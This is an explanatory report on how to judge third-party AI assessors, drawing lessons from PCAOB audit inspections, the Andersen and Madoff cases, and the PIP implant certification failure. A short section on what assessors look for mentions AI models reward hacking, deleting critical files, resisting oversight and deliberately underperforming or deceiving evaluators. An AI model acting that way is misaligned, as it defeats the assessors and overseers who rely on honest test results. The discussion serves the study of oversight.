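# Third-party AI assessors: how to judge their competence, independence and effect

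## What a third-party assessor does and how to judge one

A third-party AI assessor is a person or organisation that examines an AI company's systems or safety practices from outside and reports on them to others. The field is young. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has perhaps a few hundred full-time staff, most of them at a handful of non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and at government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other industries have relied on outside assessors for far longer. Accountants audit company books, and laboratories test toys and electrical goods before they go on sale.

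Knowing which assessors to trust has become urgent because six large AI companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### The three roles

The developer is the company that builds the AI system. The assessor examines the system. The relying party is anyone who acts on the findings, such as a regulator deciding whether to step in, a hospital choosing a model, an insurer setting a premium, or a member of the public who has no contract with the developer or the assessor.

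Accountants use other names for the same three parties. *Three party relationship*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the users. Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. If a report is meant for publication, the practitioner cannot know who will read it. Under the guidance, the practitioner should then accept the job only if a typical user is identifiable, because otherwise they cannot tell which criteria suit the work. This is hard to apply to AI, where "the public" includes both a worried parent and a biosecurity official, who need quite different tests.

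The word "third-party" has a stricter meaning in product testing than in most AI announcements. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, an assessment is third-party only if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control does first-party work. Regulators who enforce consumer protection law count as second parties because they represent users. The government AI institutes might also count as second parties on a strict reading, although Brundage and colleagues treat them as third parties.

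Industry uses the term "third-party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists "supplementation" among the functions of third-party assessment, meaning that outside specialists design tests for a developer's internal use. This work can be valuable, but if the developer controls it, it is first-party under ISO/IEC's definition. A reader who learns that "external experts" tested a model should therefore find out who was in charge of them.

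### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

A developer's staff know their system better than outsiders do, and the Frontier Model Forum is right that outside assessment complements internal testing and cannot replace it. Brundage and colleagues still want outsiders involved because developers cannot foresee every risk their systems create for other people, and because close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. Developers also compete on speed, so a safety team may come under pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early to meet a release date. The relying party can't check for itself by reading the developer's publications, because many of the details it would need are confidential, some for good reason, since a full account of how a safeguard works would also help people break it.

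In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated so much of its authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests inside the company. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

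There is some evidence that outsiders do better than insiders at assessing AI. The UK and US institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These successes show that outsiders can catch what insiders miss, but not how often they do, because a list of problems found leaves out the ones that everyone overlooked. Outsiders also have a handicap. Brundage and colleagues report that most of them see only what an ordinary user of the system sees.

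### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, as in the pre-release testing by the UK and US institutes. Somebody still has to decide whether the results are acceptable.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. For instance, METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then state publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. METR did not need to measure the model to do this.

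ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms claims about things that have already happened, from validation, which assesses claims about an intended future use and can confirm only that they are plausible. Much of what the public wants to know about AI requires validation. An assessor can verify that a developer ran a certain test on a certain date. But the claim that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop a biological weapon is partly a forecast of what strangers will manage to do with it, so an assessor can confirm at most that it is plausible and should not certify it as true.

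An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of whether claims are true or standards are met, and it ends in a stated conclusion. It may draw on both evaluations and verifications. ISO/IEC adds that the auditor must know the requirements before starting, so they can't be chosen to fit the results. The nearest AI example is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's method, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels, but concede that auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so its assessment of the review is not fully independent.

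These distinctions matter most when a developer advertises its safety work. A customer who reads "independently evaluated" learns that someone measured something, but not whether anyone checked the developer's claims or what the evaluator concluded.

### What AI assessors look for

Assessors look mainly for two kinds of problem. One is a dangerous capability, an ability that could enable severe harm, such as help with making weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. The system may be doing exactly what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user. Such abilities are hard to test for. The Frontier Model Forum notes that questions about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Similarly, a good score on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice computer system to find a hidden piece of text, may reflect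 skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks.

Misalignment occurs when a system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend, and it can happen without an ill-intentioned user. A model might permanently delete critical files during a routine job, or earn a high score in training by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The most extreme cases are systems that resist human attempts to oversee or correct them.

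An assessor testing for a dangerous capability tries to find the most a system can do, while one testing for misalignment tries to find what it will do when left to itself. In both cases the system may distort the results, since Brundage and colleagues expect more capable models to be more likely to perform badly on purpose or give deceptive answers. A financial auditor's client may lie, but the ledger does not react to the audit. An assessor's findings are also only a lower bound, because the worst behaviour possible may be much worse than the worst seen in a test.

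### Competence, independence and effectiveness

An assessor is competent if it can find a serious problem when there is one. It is independent if it has no ties that would give it a reason not to report a problem it finds. It is effective if its assessment changes what the developer or others do in a way that makes harm less likely.

The first two come together in a definition of audit quality that DeAngelo proposed in 1981, and which Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list as one of the two most cited. Quality, for DeAngelo, is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it:

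P(found and reported) = P(found) × P(reported, if found)

Competence raises the first factor, and independence raises the second. Effectiveness can be added as a third factor, the probability that someone acts on the report. Because the factors are multiplied, a very low value for any one of them keeps the product low even when the others are high.

As an invented example, suppose that one model in five has a serious problem and that the assessor never raises a false alarm. An assessor who finds 90% of problems and reports 90% of those found reports 81% of all problems. A clean report from this assessor lowers the chance of a serious problem from 20% to about 4.5%. A clean report from an equally skilled assessor who reports only 20% of what they find could be identical word for word, but it lowers the chance only to 17%, which is hardly worth paying for.

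The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had the skill to find misstatements in a client's accounts but did not tell investors about them. *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001) is the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, sanctioned the firm over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company. While auditing the 1993 accounts, Andersen's team quantified $128 million of misstatements from that year and earlier ones, enough to cut net income before special items by 12%. The client refused to correct them. The partners in charge consulted their seniors, up to the firm's managing partner, and Andersen still issued a clean opinion, which told investors that the accounts were fair. It also got the company's executives to sign a plan for writing off the errors, typically over five to seven years. The board's audit committee was told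 the total of the uncorrected errors but did not receive a copy of the plan. In 1998 Waste Management admitted that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion through 1996. Andersen settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

So Andersen reported the problem to the party that already knew about it, but not to the parties relying on its work. An AI assessor would be in much the same position if it gave the developer frank findings and everyone else a bland summary.

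The SEC's own failure to catch the financier Bernard Madoff is the opposite case. For at least 16 years, it didn't notice that he was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) looked for corruption and found no financial or other improper tie that had influenced the examiners' work, and no interference by senior officials. CBS News' *SEC Dropped Ball on Madoff, Watchdog Finds* reported that the inspector general judged all three examinations and both investigations incompetent. According to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*, the investigators were inexperienced and never took the basic steps that would have shown whether the scheme existed.

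In the same affair, sound warnings failed to stop the fraud, which continued until Madoff confessed in December 2008. According to Posner's *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*, the SEC had received six detailed and substantive complaints. These were tips from outsiders rather than formal assessments, but they went to the one body with the power to act, and the inspector general thought them more than enough to justify a thorough investigation.

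An assessor can also be effective without being very independent. Companies hire penetration testers, security specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, and often work with them through several rounds of repairs. This makes the system safer, but outsiders still have little reason to trust the company's claims about how safe it is. Even a mediocre assessor might do some good if Brundage and colleagues are right that expecting a review encourages developers to invest in safeguards earlier, though presumably only until developers learn how little the assessor catches.

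### Four ways in which assessors fail

*Capture* means that an assessor or regulator serves the interests of those it is meant to check. Careers and familiarity can cause it as easily as bribes can. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer that Waste Management had employed as a public company was a former Andersen auditor. Giving advice can also lead to capture. Andersen did so much consulting for Enron, an energy company that later collapsed in an accounting scandal, that it was auditing work it had helped to design. ICAEW has a modest rule against this, under which a practitioner who reviews a client's readiness before the formal assessment should not help design the client's controls.

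*Fee dependence* is reliance on income from the party being assessed, which can end the relationship. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also considered its billings to Waste Management when it set the pay of the lead partner for that client. AI assessors also need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model, so a non-profit that refuses all fees may still hesitate to publish something damaging.

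Assessors with *low expertise* can fail without any bad motive, as the Madoff examiners did. Brundage and colleagues draw the same lesson from aviation, where overseers who cannot afford to keep their own technical experts risk becoming "rubber stamps" for the companies they oversee. This risk is serious in AI. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members hire the assessors, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

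*Checklist testing* means confirming that listed steps were taken without finding out whether the system is safe. Experts do it too, because a completed step is easy to document and defend afterwards. An assessor might confirm that a developer has a policy for blocking weapons-related requests, that a manager approved it and that staff took the training, but never try to get a weapons-related answer out of the model.

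Capture and fee dependence make an assessor less independent, while low expertise and checklist testing make it less competent. Even an assessor with none of these problems can write a sound report that nobody acts on. That is usually the fault of whoever received the report, or of an arrangement that gave nobody a duty to respond.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer must appoint an assessor for a new model due for release in six weeks. The assessor will charge $2 million a year, which would bring its total yearly revenue to $12 million, so this client would supply a sixth of its income. These numbers are invented, but six weeks is, if anything, generous, because Brundage and colleagues found that AI assessors rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days.

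## What inspections of financial auditors have found

The developer in the invented case would have very little information for comparing AI assessors by their past work. Investors have much more about financial auditors, because a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), re-examines a sample of finished audits every year and publishes its findings on each firm. Some proposals for regulating AI auditors are modeled on the PCAOB. Its inspectors have repeatedly found that experienced, well-paid auditors signed opinions without enough evidence. In 2025 the largest firms' results improved so sharply that a former PCAOB lawyer publicly asked whether the auditors or the inspectors had changed.

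### Enron, Wirecard and the case for inspection

Before 2002, American accounting firms largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. That ended after Enron, a client of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, collapsed in late 2001 and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

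*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (Ho, 2026) reports that Demetrios Logothetis, who chairs the PCAOB and spent 40 years at the accounting firm EY, attributes Andersen's failure at Enron to poor quality control. Andersen let the partner who signed each audit make the final decision on the accounting. Its technical specialists told the Enron partner the correct treatment, and the partner ignored them. Most accounts of Enron focus instead on Andersen's fees, about $52 million for auditing and consulting together. The two explanations are compatible, since a partner's freedom to overrule the experts does most damage when the client pays that much. A rule requiring consultation would not have been enough, since the partners on the Waste Management audit did consult their seniors.

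In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY's German firm had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held the sum of up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to keep there. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Writing to a bank to confirm a balance takes no special expertise, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the failure. The auditors accepted evidence supplied by people with a reason to falsify it. An AI assessor who relies on a developer's own summary of its test logs runs the same risk.

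### How the PCAOB inspects

The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy, so it does not depend on fees from the auditors it inspects. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 US-listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

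According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), inspectors choose roughly three-quarters of the audits they review at annually inspected firms because something about them looks risky, such as a recent merger or assets that are hard to value. They draw most of the rest at random, and a small team picks a few more to study new kinds of risk. The firm has no say in which of its audits they review.

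Inspectors review only a few "focus areas" of an audit, usually the complicated ones or those where auditors have made mistakes before. They read the auditor's working papers and interview the team. By then the auditor has issued its opinion, in most cases less than seven months earlier.

If the inspectors still think something is missing after talking to the team, they set it out in a written comment and the firm replies. The PCAOB then decides what goes into the report, and in which part:

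- Part I.A lists audits in which the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed.
- Part I.B covers other breaches of auditing standards.
- Part I.C covers possible breaches of the independence rules.
- Part II criticises the firm's system of quality control. It stays secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months.

The secrecy of Part II gives firms a reason to fix the problems described there, but not all firms do. In 2024 the board ruled on whether firms had fixed the problems described in 101 inspection reports, and in about a third of cases it found at least one criticism unresolved.

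### What a deficiency does and does not prove

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one deficiency listed in Part I.A of the inspection report, so an audit with one counts the same as an audit with five.

Accounts can be correct even when inspectors find a deficiency in the audit. For example, an auditor who never checks a warehouse may sign accounts in which the stock figure is right. After a finding, audit firms often do the missing work, which may confirm the original opinion or uncover an error that the company must correct by restating its accounts.

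The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the audit profession, stresses that inspected audits rarely lead to restatements. According to its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), only one of the 312 audits by the six largest firms that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. Of the 312, 39 had Part I.A deficiencies.

This is some comfort, though less than it seems. The PCAOB says its inspectors usually lack the information to judge whether a gap in the evidence hides an error, and that only more work by the auditor can settle the question. So the firm that left the gap also decides how hard to look into it, and a restatement would embarrass both the firm and its client. The PCAOB holds that investors could not rely on the opinion when the auditor signed it, whatever anyone found later. This standard is sensible for people who must act on an opinion before the facts are known.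 By the same standard, an assessor who approves an AI model without testing it is at fault even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### The results since 2020

The "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of US stock market value. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) gives the rates up to 2024, and Jha gives those for 2025.

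| Inspection year | Big Four deficiency rate | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

The PCAOB has since revised its early estimate of 39% for 2024 to 38%. The rate was worst in 2023, more than 20 years after Enron, when nearly half of the audits inspected across all firms lacked enough evidence.

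*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) breaks the figures down by firm. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives some of the counts.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
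| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |

BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms, did far worse than the Big Four even in their best year, but so few of their audits were inspected that a single one moves their rates by more than three percentage points. Firms outside the US that belong to no global network had a rate of 58%. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate programme. In 2025 it found faults in 66% of those it inspected, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) gives the number inspected as 103.

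These rates can't be generalized to all audits, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review for their risk. Only the audits chosen at random could support a general estimate. In 2023, 39% of these appeared in Part I.A, compared with 40% of those chosen for risk, so selecting by risk barely helped inspectors find deficient audits. In 2024 the rate for audits chosen at random halved to 19%, while the rate for those chosen for risk fell only slightly, to 37%.

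In the same PCAOB report, the share of randomly chosen audits with any deficiency rose from 67% to 76% in the year that the share with a serious deficiency halved. Inspectors had begun to carry out certain procedures on every audit they reviewed, which may explain some of the extra minor findings. Still, because about three in four audits had some deficiency, the headline rate of serious ones depends heavily on where the PCAOB draws the line between serious and minor.

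### Where auditors fall short

Inspectors find the most deficiencies in much the same areas each year. Revenue comes first, followed by items such as inventory, company takeovers, investments and expected losses on loans. Many of these require the company's management to make an estimate, such as the value of a newly bought business. Auditors do better on routine matters. In 2024, inspectors found deficiencies in 10% of cases when they looked at less complex areas that they seldom review.

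The PCAOB warns that auditors may "anchor on management's estimates" and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them. Its examples of failed work include these:

- A team obtained evidence that contradicted its first assessment of risk and did not revise the assessment.
- A team noticed that some of the data in its revenue analysis had nothing to do with revenue, and carried on without considering what that meant for its tests.
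- A team did no work at all on the main assumptions behind revenue from a long contract.
- A team relied on reports from the client's computer system without testing the controls meant to keep them accurate and complete.

Judging a valuation model takes expertise, and some of these failures probably reflect a lack of it. Lack of expertise can't explain the second example, because the team had already spotted the problem. Testing whether a report is complete is basic work, yet Ho and Flook list untested data and reports among the most common deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton. In all these cases, the auditors were willing to take the client's material as given. Technical training alone will not fix that, and an examination that tests only an assessor's technical knowledge will not detect it.

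Auditors have similar trouble with internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch its own errors. One common control is a manager's review of a forecast before it goes into the accounts. Auditors often fail to evaluate how the manager decided whether the numbers were reasonable. An auditor who just checks for the manager's signature is doing checklist testing, because the signature proves only that a review took place.

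### The dispute over the 2025 results

The Big Four's rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. Both sides accept the count and disagree about what changed.

The firms say their audits got better. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, attributes the drop directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI. When rates fell in 2024, the PCAOB's staff credited more in-person work, more training for junior auditors, stronger central support and closer supervision. These explanations are plausible, but the firms have reputations to protect and the regulator has reason to take credit, and nobody has measured how much any of these steps contributed.

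George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, made the opposite case in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026. He suggests that a weakened regulator may have gone easy on the largest firms. He concedes that this is speculation, since the law keeps most of the inspection process secret, but he finds it even more speculative to think that all four firms improved so much at once.

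#### What the statistics can show

The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the four firms. EY went from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to 3 out of 64. Kramer puts the odds that chance alone produced EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000, and the odds for the Big Four together at 1 in 14,000. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the calculations and Kramer checked them. The exact odds for EY depend on the test used, but they are below 1 in 1,000 with any standard test.

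Such a calculation assumes that the quality of the audits, the way inspectors chose them and the standard they applied all stayed the same. It then gives the probability that chance alone would produce a fall this large. If that probability is tiny, some part of the assumption is probably false, but the calculation cannot show which part. Better audits would produce 3 out of 64, but so would an easier selection, more lenient inspectors or a board that struck out findings at the end. Kramer makes the same point. The calculation also somewhat overstates how unlikely the fall was, because EY is the most extreme of four firms and because inspectors did not choose most of the audits at random.

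The trend lines are weaker evidence. Kramer extends the results from 2022 to 2024 and gets an expected deficiency rate of 17% for 2025, or 14% if the line starts in 2023. With 256 Big Four audits inspected, the gap between those forecasts and the actual 8% is 16 to 24 audits. But a line through two or three points is a poor forecast, and this one starts at the peak. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, when Deloitte had only 2 deficient audits out of 53. Compared with that, 8% looks more like a recovery that went past the 2020 level than an unprecedented result, although the speed of the fall from 2024 to 2025 is still odd.

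#### The dates and the pressure on the regulator

In 2025 the PCAOB's reports on Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC all had the same February date. In 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, and the PCAOB published all four together in August. Kramer thinks the more likely explanation is that firms contested their draft findings and the board removed some. Kramer doubts that newly appointed board members needed two more months to get used to EY's report than to Deloitte's.

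The rules give a firm 30 days to object to a draft inspection report, and the PCAOB may change any finding. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the findings that remain. King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), a note from a law firm that defends auditors, told clients two weeks before publication that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. It also advised any firm seeking SEC review to request an order removing every trace of a deleted finding, so that readers of the report would not know it had existed.

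The PCAOB has been under pressure. The House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The SEC removed four of the five board members (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The board's 2026 budget was cut to $362.1 million, and its workforce is shrinking (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, puts the staff reduction at about 5%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* does not present the budget cut as major. PCAOB chair Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, the firm with the steepest improvement. Kramer notes that neither body has said whether they recused themselves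 from decisions about the firm.

Disciplinary cases also fell, from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and penalties halved to about $17.6 million. These declines don't support Kramer's argument much. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) adds that the PCAOB had finalised most of the 2025 cases before its previous chair was forced out that July.

#### How well the suspicion holds up

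Kramer's main suspicion is that someone deleted findings between the draft and the final report, when the new board was in office. *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, a post on the blog Going Concern, objects that the new board members arrived only in 2026, after the 2025 inspection cycle. That timing would rebut a claim that the new board had told inspectors to overlook problems, but it doesn't rule out later deletions.

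Better evidence for real improvement comes from September 2025, before the new board could edit anything. Ho reported at the time that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, had announced that preliminary results again showed fewer problems at the six largest firms. Botic said the PCAOB could state this "with certainty", but he could not yet say how large the fall was.

Neither explanation fully fits the results for other firms. The rate for mid-sized US firms outside the global networks fell from 52% to 18%. That is a bigger fall than the Big Four's, which is hard to explain by special treatment for the most powerful firms. It could reflect more lenient inspections of all firms, but that should also have lowered the rate for foreign members of the global networks, which rose slightly from 24% to 26%.

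Kramer also complained that the PCAOB had published no analysis of the improvement, although it had published one the year before. Its staff released an analysis in October 2026, but Jha quotes Logothetis as saying that the PCAOB is still "working to identify the factors" behind the results.

Part of the fall is very probably real, but nobody outside the process can tell how much. The drafts would show this. A firm may legally show them to the audit committee of any company it audits, and Kramer suggests that committees ask what changed between the draft and the final version, and who requested the changes. An AI assessor's client or regulator could ask the same questions if every draft were kept.

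### Does inspection improve audits?

A falling deficiency rate doesn't by itself show that audits in general have improved, because firms prepare for inspection. According to Ho, Logothetis recalled that firms work out which of their audits the PCAOB is likely to choose and "send an army of people" to review the working papers. The audits that inspectors see may therefore improve more than the rest. Random selection limits this problem. A recent rule will also help by cutting the time firms have to finalise their files after issuing a report from 45 days to 14, which leaves less opportunity to tidy them up improperly.

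Researchers have looked for effects that audit firms cannot produce just by improving their paperwork. In a 2016 study in the Journal of Accounting and Economics, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. These are indirect signs of a good audit, and countries that refused inspections may differ from the others in ways that affected the results. But reporting such problems can upset the client who pays the auditor, and auditors were more willing to do it when their work might be inspected.

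Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reached a compatible result in 2017 using American data on audits of internal controls. After inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's internal control audits, the firm gave adverse opinions to more clients, including clients whose accounts contained errors. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the firms were doing more work. The two studies are reasonable evidence that inspection improves audits on average, but neither shows that it would catch another fraud like Enron's.

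Inspection results differ between countries, so no single regulator's figures should be given too much weight. The UK's Financial Reporting Council sorts inspected audits into four grades. At the largest firms, the share in the top two rose from 71% in its 2020/21 cycle to 77% in 2022/23. Over roughly the same period, the Big Four's deficiency rate in the US rose from 16% to 26%. The same four networks dominate both markets, but their British and American firms are separate businesses and the two regulators measure different things. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports a survey by the international forum of audit regulators, which found that the worldwide share of inspected audits with at least one finding has risen slowly since 2022 and rose again in 2025.

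The American figures may soon become harder to compare with those from earlier years, because Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and says that inspections of individual audits will focus on the most serious risks. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks an airline's maintenance records and internal processes instead of picking out aircraft to examine. A sound system does protect more audits than inspectors could ever read. However, the same agency relied on a manufacturer's internal processes when it certified the 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes. Audit inspectors also had to open individual files to find that teams were ignoring evidence they had already collected.

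## What inspections of product certifiers have found

In the European Union, private companies decide whether medical devices such as pacemakers and breast implants may go on sale. They can visit the factory and test the product, so they depend less than financial auditors on what a client tells them. Yet a large German certifier failed for more than seven years to notice that a client was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The scandal led to joint inspections of the certifiers and to much stricter rules. The EU is now considering loosening some of those rules.

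### How notified bodies work

A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that an EU state designates to check products before they can be sold. Manufacturers of medium- and high-risk medical devices must use one. If the device passes, the body issues a certificate and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU and in Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Türkiye.

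*Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices* (Stange and Julian, 2026) describes three kinds of work that a notified body does before it issues a certificate. The body audits the manufacturer's quality system (its procedures for controlling design and production), reviews the technical file on the device, including the clinical evidence, and tests sample devices. Stange is an executive at TÜV SÜD, one of the larger notified bodies. Other countries give private certifiers less power. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration, a government agency, approves new devices itself, and Japan leaves only the low-risk ones to private certifiers.

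The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Every certificate gives access to the same market, so one from the most lenient body is worth as much to the manufacturer as one from the strictest, and it may be cheaper and quicker to get.

### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which first approved its quality system in October 1997. PIP declared that it filled its implants with a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil. French criminal investigators later established that PIP had begun using a different gel in October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation.

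In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so PIP needed approval for the design of its implants as well as for its quality system. It applied on 25 February 2004, days before the deadline. TÜV approved the design 19 days later, on 15 March. By then PIP had been using the wrong gel for more than a year, so the approved file described a product that PIP no longer consistently made.

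According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts 13 inspections between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) attributes the long delay to the announced visits and the lack of laboratory tests on the implants. Unannounced visits give a manufacturer no time to prepare, and the law already allowed them, but certifiers hardly ever made them.

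Surgeons exposed the problem by reporting an unusual number of ruptured implants. The French medicines regulator inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained an undeclared gel. It recalled them on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. The regulator's two-day inspection found what TÜV had missed for years, although the regulator had the advantage of knowing that something was wrong.

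Up to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, including about 40,000 in the UK and 30,000 in France. In 2014 the EU's scientific advisers found no convincing medical reason to remove intact implants. By then many women had already chosen to have theirs removed. More than 18,000 French women did so, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

#### The missing purchases

TÜV could have become suspicious without opening an implant, by comparing PIP's gel purchases with its production. PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, and it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors visited PIP from 24 to 26 November 2004. Some of the auditors later told criminal investigators that checking the raw material supply was one of the first steps in such a visit.

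The German courts understood that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records, while the French courts found that TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department. On either account, nobody compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it made.

TÜV argued in court that this comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, work out how much of it the implants needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. A full reconciliation would take that work, but even without one, an auditor should have questioned why PIP bought none of the main ingredient for a whole year.

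TÜV Rheinland also presents itself as a victim. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP hid all evidence of the other gel and that TÜV's job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. The criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded TÜV. TÜV's auditors therefore missed the problem, whereas Arthur Andersen found the problem at Waste Management and kept quiet. The TÜV audits are a clear case of checklist testing, because the auditors confirmed that PIP had a purchasing procedure without finding out what it bought.

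An AI developer could make the same substitution by giving an assessor one version of a model and releasing another. The assessor can guard against this by testing the released version too. It could also compare the computing power the developer has paid for with the training runs it has disclosed, which is roughly the check that TÜV did not make.

### What the courts required of the certifier

PIP was insolvent, so many of the women sued TÜV. One of them, a German patient named Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000. The lower German courts rejected her claim, holding that certification was not meant to protect patients and that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious.

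Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the law on certifying medical devices. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the certifiers, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have "a duty to be alert", and if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take every step needed to meet their obligations. The court's summary of the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that certifiers are there to protect the people who use the devices, contrary to what the lower German courts had held. The Court of Justice left each country to decide when patients could claim damages.

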